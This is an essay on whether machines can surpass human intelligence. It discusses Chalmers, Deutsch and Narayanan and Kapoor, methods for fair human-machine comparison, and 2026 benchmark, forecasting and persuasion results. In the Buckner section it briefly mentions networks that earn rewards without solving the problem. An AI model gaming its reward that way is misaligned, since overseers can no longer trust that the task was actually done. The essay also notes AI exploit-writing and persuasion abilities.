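Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but we can't improve the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into software has the same drawback, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. But if the machine is a learning program, its developers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer, and Chalmers thinks this would probably make it more intelligent than humans.

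Someone who thinks humans are at the limit has to reject the extension premise. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics may limit intelligence, but he sees little reason to think we are near that limit, and it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach it so recently. He also considers the possibility that we are on a local peak, where every small change makes things worse even though higher peaks exist elsewhere. He replies that minds can vary in a huge number of ways, and that designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a distant design without passing through those in between.

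The argument depends mostly on the amplification premise, which relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines never get more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

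These percentages have no definite meaning because nobody has a unit of intelligence. Chalmers admits that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, and he asks only for a scale that roughly matches our intuitions. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious objection of this kind. His main reply is that small differences in ability seem to have large effects on what people design, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. This is weak evidence because Turing also had the mathematics and electronics of his time, and a person of equal ability in 1700 would not have designed a computer.

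If the proportionality thesis is false, machines could still surpass us modestly. The thesis matters only for the claim that they will far surpass us.

The argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Chalmers points out that programming ability alone might be enough, if better programmers can write programs that program better than they do. Other abilities would improve too, to the extent that they depend on programming ability or that very good programmers can build systems that have them. He thinks this is more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

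### Neurons and computer chips

Chalmers gives a general reason to doubt that brains are near the limit of what physics allows. Bostrom gives figures in *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

| | Brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of one element | about 200 cycles a second | about 2 billion cycles a second |
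| Signal speed | at most 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
| Largest size for a round trip under 10 milliseconds | about 0.11 cubic metres | about the size of a dwarf planet |
| Number of elements | somewhat under 100 billion neurons | no limit until very high physical ones |
| Copying | slow, and a child inherits none of its parents' knowledge | fast and exact |

A chip's basic cycle is ten million times faster than a neuron's, and its signals can travel about 2.5 million times faster. Signal speed also limits the brain's size, because signals take longer to cross a larger brain. A nerve signal covers 1.2 metres in 10 milliseconds, so for it to make a round trip in that time, no two parts of the brain can be more than 60 centimetres apart.

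Copying may matter as much as speed. Training another surgeon takes many years, but a company can copy a program almost at once. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that pool their knowledge every hour, so that each knows everything the others have learned. He notes that this would work only if they all stored their knowledge in a common format.

These figures are good evidence that physics allows machines far larger and faster than a brain, but not that such machines would be more intelligent. A sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of ours, and a calculator's chip is much faster than a neuron. A chip ten million times faster than a neuron also doesn't make a computer think ten million times faster than a person, because billions of neurons work at once and a computer may need many steps to do what one of them does. In 2014, Bostrom thought the brain's total computing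 power still compared well with that of computers.

If a program could do a research chemist's job as well as a good chemist, its owner could move it to faster chips or run a thousand copies of it, neither of which is possible with a human chemist. Hardware therefore matters a great deal once the software exists, which is a reason to doubt that machines would stop at the human level.

### The village idiot and Einstein

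Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) describes intelligence as a line that starts with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee, then the "village idiot" and Einstein almost touching, and continues far beyond them. People tend to imagine the full range as a line with a very slow person at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky places the two men close together because their brains are nearly the same, with the same parts in the same arrangement, while a chimpanzee's differs much more. He says a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was Einstein.

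Yudkowsky recalls showing the diagram at a conference in 2006, where the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was astonished, but Hofstadter had a point. The diagram shows how much brain designs differ, and we are usually more interested in what people can do. By that standard, the distance between being unable to add up a bill and discovering general relativity is enormous.

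If the whole human range were tiny, we might also expect machines to cross it quickly. In chess they took thirty years, from Mac Hack's win over Dreyfus to Deep Blue's over Kasparov. (This is only a rough guide, because it measures the engineers' progress as well as the distance.)

However, Yudkowsky's observation about brains supports his conclusion in another way. If a small change in a brain makes the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein, then small changes in design can have very large effects, and it would be odd if Einstein's brain contained the last change that helped. Yudkowsky adds that evolution did not design our brains for science. We need our full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads, which a very simple machine does easily. He compares Einstein's achievement to building the fastest car ever made of jelly, from which we would learn little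 about how fast cars can go.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks humans are already at the upper limit of what a mind can understand. He expects that people could one day build machines that think, and that these could be faster than a brain or have more memory. But he denies that they could have ideas we could never grasp, because he thinks humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain.

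Deutsch defends this in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that this "cannot be so", and his argument concerns both hardware and explanation.

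On hardware, Deutsch agrees with Hassabis that a brain can in principle run any program, given enough time and memory. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) concludes that we can think anything a machine can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can remove both limitations. We have used technology to help us think since the invention of writing.

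Deutsch argues that if humans could not understand something even with unlimited computers, it would be inexplicable. In his view, claiming that superior beings could understand it is as arbitrary as believing in the Greek gods.

In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how this fits with the differences between people. He said that more than a fifth of American adults can't do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, except in cases such as brain damage, the obstacle is what people have learned and what they want to learn. He compared such adults to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study. He also guessed that an ape could have a human intellect if somebody rewired its brain neuron by neuron.

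#### A million times faster

A large enough difference in speed may be more than a matter of degree. A machine that thought exactly as a person does, but a million times faster, would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds and a forty-year career's in 21 minutes. A person would need 114 years to repeat one hour of its thinking. According to Deutsch, nothing in that hour is beyond human understanding, but nobody would live long enough to get through it.

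Deutsch could fairly reply that we don't have to repeat the work to understand the result. A student can learn in a term what took mathematicians a century to discover, because a good textbook leaves out the dead ends. But this works only if a short explanation exists. If the shortest one took 114 years to read, no human would understand the result.

Memory raises a similar problem. According to Bostrom, we can keep only four or five items in mind at once. With pencil and paper, we can check every step of a very long argument without understanding the whole. A person could in principle carry out AlphaZero's calculations by hand, over an extremely long time, and win a game of chess without knowing why the moves were good. One of Deutsch's critics in the online discussion similarly argues that a child in kindergarten could learn to manipulate the symbols of advanced mathematics correctly without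 knowing what any of it was for.

A million times more speed or memory is only a difference of degree if we ask what somebody could work out with unlimited time and paper, but it is large enough to count as a difference in kind if we ask what they can understand or do in a lifetime. The second question is more useful for comparing people with machines, for the same reason that LeCun's question was more useful than Hassabis's.

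Deutsch also says that we could use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. Perhaps we could, but someone who thought a million times faster than a brain can would be doing nearly all of that thinking in a machine. Whether we call this a human who kept up or a machine that took over is partly a choice of words, but people who kept their ordinary brains would fall behind either way.

Deutsch's argument about explanation is less convincing. Rees said that humans might be unable to grasp some explanations, not that some things have no explanation. Chimpanzees can't follow quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch answers that chimpanzees don't explain things at all, and that humans acquired the whole ability in a single jump. He calls this a tentative assumption. It is also very hard to test, because no human could give an example of an idea that no human can have.

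### People with tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that people can keep up by using technology, though they don't claim that we can understand everything. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject diagrams like Yudkowsky's because nobody has a good definition of intelligence that applies to different species, let alone a way to measure it on one line. They prefer to discuss power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies and brains as our distant ancestors but vastly more power because of knowledge and tools. They conclude that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI".

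Narayanan and Kapoor compare machines with people who can use those machines. By this standard, it is true almost by definition that machines haven't surpassed humans, even at chess, because a person with a chess program can always play the move it recommends. Genewein and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their human experts only the technology of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the human in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Their comparison is useful for thinking about who controls a machine, but it can't show how far machines could exceed human ability.

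Narayanan and Kapoor think that machines far outperform us at chess because chess rewards speed, and that speed doesn't matter much in most areas of life. They say that many areas have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the outcome depends on chance, and that people there already make almost as few mistakes as possible.

### A fair coin

As with tic-tac-toe, superintelligence would be no help in calling a fair coin before it is tossed, which is the clearest case because any method will be right half the time on average. If 1,024 people each call ten tosses at random, on average one of them will get all ten right, but that person has no better chance than anyone else on the eleventh.

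The same applies if you give a probability instead of a simple call. Forecasters often use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the probability you gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If you say 50 per cent for heads, you score 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. If you say 70 per cent, you score 0.09 for heads and 0.49 for tails, an average of 0.29. No forecast has a better expected score than 50 per cent.

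But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. A machine that could film the coin as it left the thumb and measure its speed and spin might predict the landing quite well. Some of what looks like chance is therefore missing information, and a machine might be able to get more of that information. Weather forecasts improved partly because satellites showed forecasters the clouds over the oceans.

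### The prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor turned their view into a prediction that people can test. They expect relatively few real-world mental tasks on which AI will leave people far behind, and name two on which it won't:

- **Forecasting.** AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at predicting geopolitical events, such as elections. They are especially confident about teams of trained people with simple automated tools.
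- **Persuasion.** AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

A machine wouldn't refute the prediction by merely equalling trained forecasters, beating untrained people, or doing better at forecasting sports. On persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside experiments in which people lose nothing by changing their minds, or lose only a small sum such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity. They also say they aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as a forecaster's overconfidence or a persuader's limited patience. This uncertainty makes the prediction harder to test, because a machine might win by being better calibrated or more patient.

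The essay *AI is not normal technology* treats both predictions as false or soon to be false. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their general view. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) allowed that strong artificial general intelligence might emerge, but said that until then AI would function mainly as a normal technology. In June 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were about as accurate as people with outstanding forecasting records. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that too few of the benchmark's questions resembled the new geopolitical problems its clients ask about.

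Whether machines can do much better than those people depends on how much of the remaining error is due to chance. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, discusses a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves, one of its authors, uses to argue that there is little room for improvement. In that study, betting markets beat simple statistical formulas by only about 3 per cent on American football games and 6 per cent on film revenues. Alexander replies that sports leagues try hard to keep their games unpredictable, for example by capping what teams can spend on players. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than the score from always guessing 50 per cent. On Metaculus, a forecasting site with mostly geopolitical questions, the professionals beat that baseline by 0.13.

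Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25, so the professionals on Metaculus must average about 0.12. A perfect forecaster would score 0, but nobody knows how much of that 0.12 is due to chance. Alexander makes three rough guesses at the limit by comparing AI with earlier advances in forecasting and chess. If a market gives a 50 per cent chance to something that will happen, his guesses imply that the best possible machine would on average say 54, 56 or 62 per cent. He doesn't claim much precision for these figures, and he puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70 per cent.

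If the true figure is at the low end, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that machines will never be dramatically better at this, but a small advantage can still be valuable. A gambler who wins 54 per cent of even-money bets can expect to make £800 from a thousand £10 bets.

### Chess

Chess involves no luck or hidden information, so a player who loses has always made a mistake that a better player could have avoided. Alexander measures the best programs' lead over humans by the handicap they can give, such as starting without one of their pawns. When a machine first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans back in front. The handicap needed has since risen to about 2.4 pawns and may still be rising.

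When our best experts seem to be near the limit of a task, that is weak evidence that they are. In 1990 a chess fan could reasonably have concluded that the champion's games were close to perfect, because no one alive could point out most of the mistakes. Forecasting may be another example. The best forecasters of 2010 probably seemed close to the limit too, but Alexander reports that a team called Samotsvety has since done consistently better than ordinary superforecasters, at least by the team's own somewhat generous accounting.

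The argument about irreducible error doesn't apply to mathematics and hardly applies to programming, because chance plays no part in whether a proof is valid and very little in whether a program works. In many other jobs, some mistakes are avoidable and some aren't. Two patients with identical test results may respond differently to the same drug, and if nothing measurable distinguishes them, no doctor can predict which will recover. But a doctor who remembered every published case might recognise a rare disease that nobody else in the hospital had heard of.

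## How to compare people and machines fairly

To find out whether a machine has outperformed doctors or forecasters, researchers usually test both. The scores show how each performed on one occasion, so we have to infer what each can do. People often make this inference differently for machines than for humans.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, which is what they are able to do. If a native English speaker says "I swimmed yesterday", nobody concludes that she doesn't know the past tense of "swim", because she has only made a slip. A student who copies from a neighbour may get full marks without knowing anything about the subject.

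Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that we should be as careful in judging machines as psychologists are in judging infants and animals. Babies drop their toys, which can look like ignorance of gravity, but the cause seems to be clumsy hands. When psychologists show them puppet shows, so that they only have to look, they stare longer at an object that floats with nothing under it, which suggests that they expect things to fall.

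Making allowances doesn't always change the result. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the difference between chimpanzees and children appears to be real.

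Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, or people the limitations of machines, to see whether a difference between them disappears. For example, some image-recognition programs, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently label a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. Sometimes people and machines need different versions of a task, just as psychologists reward rats with water and human adults with money.

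Neither poor eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain one difference between people and machines. Researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, which is very easy for people, and all nine did little better than guessing. Firestone considered this difference deep, but the result covers only the networks of that time.

Firestone was asking whether machines are *like* us, so his advice needs some adjustment if we want to know whether they are *better*. A machine's speed and memory are real advantages, and limiting them to human levels would hide what we are trying to measure. A fair comparison should remove obstacles that prevent either side from showing what it can do, without removing real advantages.

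### An idealised picture of people

A fair comparison also needs an accurate picture of humans. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Critics say that neural networks need too much data, are fooled by tiny changes to a picture, reach decisions in ways nobody can explain, and find ways to earn rewards without solving the problem. Buckner replies that people have many of the same faults. For instance, we often can't explain our own decisions, and a pupil who memorises past exam answers also earns the reward without learning the subject.

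The reply about data is less convincing. AlphaGo played more than 100 million games in training, at least 2,000 times as many as its opponent Lee Sedol, who can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner argues that human learning involves more examples than people usually assume. For example, a toddler who learns the word "dog" from one dog has seen it from hundreds of angles. Lee must also have worked through many positions in his head, but probably not enough to close such a large gap. So AlphaGo learned much less efficiently, although that doesn't make it a worse player.

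### When a failure has an incidental cause

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) observe in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers are quick to doubt a language model's successes but tend to take its failures at face value. They describe two kinds of anthropocentric bias, in which people deny a machine an ability because it either fails or succeeds in a way that humans do not.

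The first, "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a failure always proves the ability is missing, when something incidental may have caused it. Suppose we want to know whether a model can tell good grammar from bad. We could show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is the better sentence. Or we could check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank tried both methods, and models often did better on the second. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill, which many fluent speakers lack too.

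Sometimes the people in a study get more help than the machine. In one experiment, people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in long sentences with clauses inside other clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

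A model may also need more time. Many people who can't multiply two large numbers in their heads can do it with pen and paper, and a model that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps. In one experiment, a model was given a passage about someone putting glow sticks in jars who had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model at first favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but favoured "glow sticks" after more steps of internal computation.

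Two processes inside a model can also interfere with each other. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It memorised many answers and then developed a general method, but for a while the memorised answers interfered with the method.

It can be hard to say which difficulties are incidental. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way, by moving the last letter forward two places to get MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or surpass the average person at puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar order, which models did badly without a computer program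 to help.

If that reply is right, a model that can run such a program should solve the shuffled puzzles. Any claim that a machine failed for an incidental reason should be testable in this way. Otherwise, one could excuse any failure by any machine.

### When the machine's method is not ours

Millière and Rathkopf call the second bias "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a machine's success because the machine didn't achieve it the way a person would. A program that looks up sums in a giant table can't add, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table. But a program with a general method can add, even if no human has ever used that method.

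They consider the objection that humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, so human thinking must be the yardstick for language models. They agree that we have to start from human abilities, since we need some idea of what to look for. But if we make being like a human part of the definition of an ability, no experiment could show that a machine has it.

They propose judging a method by how well it carries over to new cases. This seems right, and it also explains when a strange method should worry us. If we can't see how a machine gets its answers, we know less about where it will go wrong, so we need to test it on a wider range of problems.

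### Two scores for one model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The model's best score was 62.7 per cent with one setup and 99.9 per cent with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference lay in the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model has to write itself notes about anything it wants to remember. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

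| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its memory intact, Astra scored higher with no extra reasoning than it did with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had complained about the official setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every action and had to figure out the game again each time. The model could see a record of its moves, but the oldest ones disappeared as the record grew. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for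 Astra support the explanation.

The people who played these games kept their memories between moves, so the 99.9 per cent is the better figure for judging whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game as well as a person. The 62.7 per cent is also meaningful, because deciding what to write down is an ability, and a person with good notes could probably manage without those memories. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

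Both scores depend on the model and the software around it, since a language model can't play a game without some software. It matters more whether the software contributed any knowledge of the games. OpenAI says that its settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer can use them. ARC Prize also tried a more advanced setup that let Astra write and run programs, and Astra built its own solver for a maze game. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined work of the model and its tools.

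The Standard harness is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on it, and Astra scored 62.7. Many news reports instead compared the 7.8 with the 99.9, including one by The Next Web, which later admitted doing so.

Comparisons of efficiency depend on whether one counts actions or money. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. But the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, which would have paid for more than 1,400 human attempts at the rate people earned, about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

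ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of life has neither.

### The average person and the panel

ARC Prize set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. The baseline therefore excludes people who gave up and doesn't represent the average person. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the records that the average tester would score about 48 per cent on the public ones.

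The choice of which people to compare with matters even more for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in the style of Chollet's originals. When ARC Prize tested people on them, the average score was 60 per cent, and each puzzle was solved by at least two people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 95 per cent. That is 35 points above the average test-taker, but 5 points below the human score if people get credit for every puzzle that at least two of them solved.

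A group can reach 100 per cent without containing anyone exceptional. Suppose ten people try each puzzle, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of solving it. At least two of them will succeed on about 998 puzzles in 1,000, so the group's score will be almost perfect even though each member gets about four puzzles in ten wrong.

Both comparisons are legitimate. The average is more useful for judging whether Astra solves these puzzles better than most people, and the group result shows that the remaining 5 per cent can be solved. To find out whether Astra has surpassed the best individual, we would need that person's score on the same puzzles.

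### Whether current models already have general intelligence

In the Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence* (2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models already have general intelligence, if judged fairly and without anthropocentric bias. They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

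Johnson's summary for the University of California describes an argument based on three tiers of evidence for intelligence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. The argument is that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we can't require the third because hardly any humans reach it.

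Chen and his colleagues also answer the usual objections:

- Models make things up, but people have false memories and state them confidently.
- Models have no body, but we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio.
- Models act only when someone prompts them, but so did the Oracle of Delphi.
- Models need far more data than a child, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

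The answers about errors and bodies are good, but the answer about learning is weaker. The two chess masters are equally good at chess, but if both took up Go, most of us would bet on the one who had learned chess faster. General intelligence includes the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, so slow learning does count against having it.

*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because some definitions of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, require more than general intelligence.

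In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here*, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it anthropocentric to require bodily skills, which humans have. They could reply that "almost all" tasks allows for exceptions, but they would need a reason to exclude bodily skills.

Tim Maudlin disputed the claim that we should judge machines by behaviour because that is how we judge each other. An enormous table of stored replies could in principle carry on any typed conversation, and nobody would call it intelligent. When we judge a person, we also know that a human brain produced the answers. Maudlin compared this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to recognise it, but not if you know that somebody has been filling the shops with imitations.

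Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence in a machine than in a person, as Chollet argued about chess. This is a reason to test machines more widely, but it doesn't show that they would fail. A model that kept succeeding at unfamiliar problems would look less and less like a table of stored replies.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison between people and machines was unequal from the start. We get the concept of intelligence from humans, whose minds we don't fully understand, but we know how language models work because engineers built them to predict text. He thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence. To establish that a machine was intelligent, he would want evidence that its known mechanism could not fully explain what it does.

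The origin of a concept doesn't settle what it applies to. People first learned about magnetism from lodestones, but an electromagnet is still a magnet. Vannacci's requirement also has the odd consequence that if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, we would have to conclude that humans had never been intelligent. An explanation of how something works is normally compatible with a description of what it can do. "It predicts the next word" describes how engineers trained the model much better than how the model solves an equation.

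Chen and his colleagues distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence and claim only the first for machines, so their claim could be true even if machines never surpass us.

### Giving machines too much credit

The opposite error is anthropomorphism, attributing human traits to something that may lack them. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says we make this error with chatbots partly because they use language fluently. Chatbots also call themselves "I". But a language model that explains a theorem clearly may still get a simple sum wrong.

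As with IQ tests, a good score on the bar exam can mean less in a machine than in a person. No human candidate has memorised thousands of books or a large part of the internet, but a language model may have done something close to that.

Some test questions may have been in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and can solve 30 per cent of questions it hasn't seen. It will get 12 of the other 40 right and score 72, more than twice what it would score on a new test. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

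The model Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have come across those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version of the test using flaws from June to August 2026, and Astra scored 39 per cent on it. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so exposure in training may not explain the whole difference.

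New questions are the best protection, but changing old ones also helps. Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small, but they still count, so the answer is 190. All the models in the 2025 study did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. People might make the same mistakes through carelessness, so a fair comparison would give them the altered problems too.

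A machine can also be right for a bad reason on questions it has never seen. Mitchell describes a program from 2018 that was very accurate at detecting skin cancer in photographs. It was more likely to label a growth malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often measured the dangerous growths and not the harmless ones. Testing the program on pictures with the rulers cropped out would show how much it had learned about skin.

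## Where machines exceed people and where they do not

Unsolved mathematics problems and questions about next month's news are useful for comparing machines with people, because nobody has answered them yet and a model can't have memorised the answers. By late 2026 the best models did very well on the mathematics problems and about as well as professionals at predicting the news. They still failed most of the time at office work that takes a person an hour or two.

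### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best model scored about 5 per cent on the original set. In September 2026 the technology site QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that GPT-6 Astra had solved all but one of the problems in the corrected version, a score of 97.6 per cent. Probably no mathematician could match that score alone, because the problems come from so many specialities. But the people who wrote the problems knew the answers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a machine can do mathematics that no human has done.

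*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used problems that nobody had solved. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician famous for posing problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. From the 652 still open in August 2026, Bloom picked 68 for their difficulty and interest. One is to find the fewest colours needed to paint an infinite flat surface so that no two points exactly one inch apart have the same colour. Mathematicians knew only that the answer was 5, 6 or 7.

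Each of five AI systems got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent.

That 3 per cent is better evidence of superhuman ability than the 97.6 per cent. Astra solved two problems that had defeated every mathematician who had tried them, and on the other 66 it did no worse than everybody else. (It's hard to know how much this proves, because few people may have spent long on any particular problem.)

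The proofs had to be in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A correct Lean proof removes the need to trust the model (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean version of the problem matches the original and judge whether the result matters.

OpenAI has made much larger claims. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An outside advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed the findings.

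Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half of the results were released without full verification. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. Some of the remaining papers are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

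An earlier claim also gives reason for caution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

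Bloom's 68 problems provide a partial check on the new claims, because he chose them without OpenAI's input and before it had published anything. According to Epoch AI's web page for the test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release. We can't compare this directly with Astra's two, since OpenAI was not working under the same limits. But Bloom selected only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it, so even a few correct solutions would be a considerable achievement.

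### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

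The table shows how many points further each group of people moved opinions than the control conversation did, and how far ahead of them the AI systems were.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
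| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The best individual persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

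The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. The AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and his colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the accuracy of those claims didn't seem to matter much.

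Speed is a real advantage, so it is no reason to discount the result. But the advantage may not carry over to doorstep conversations, where nobody can get through 294 words in a second.

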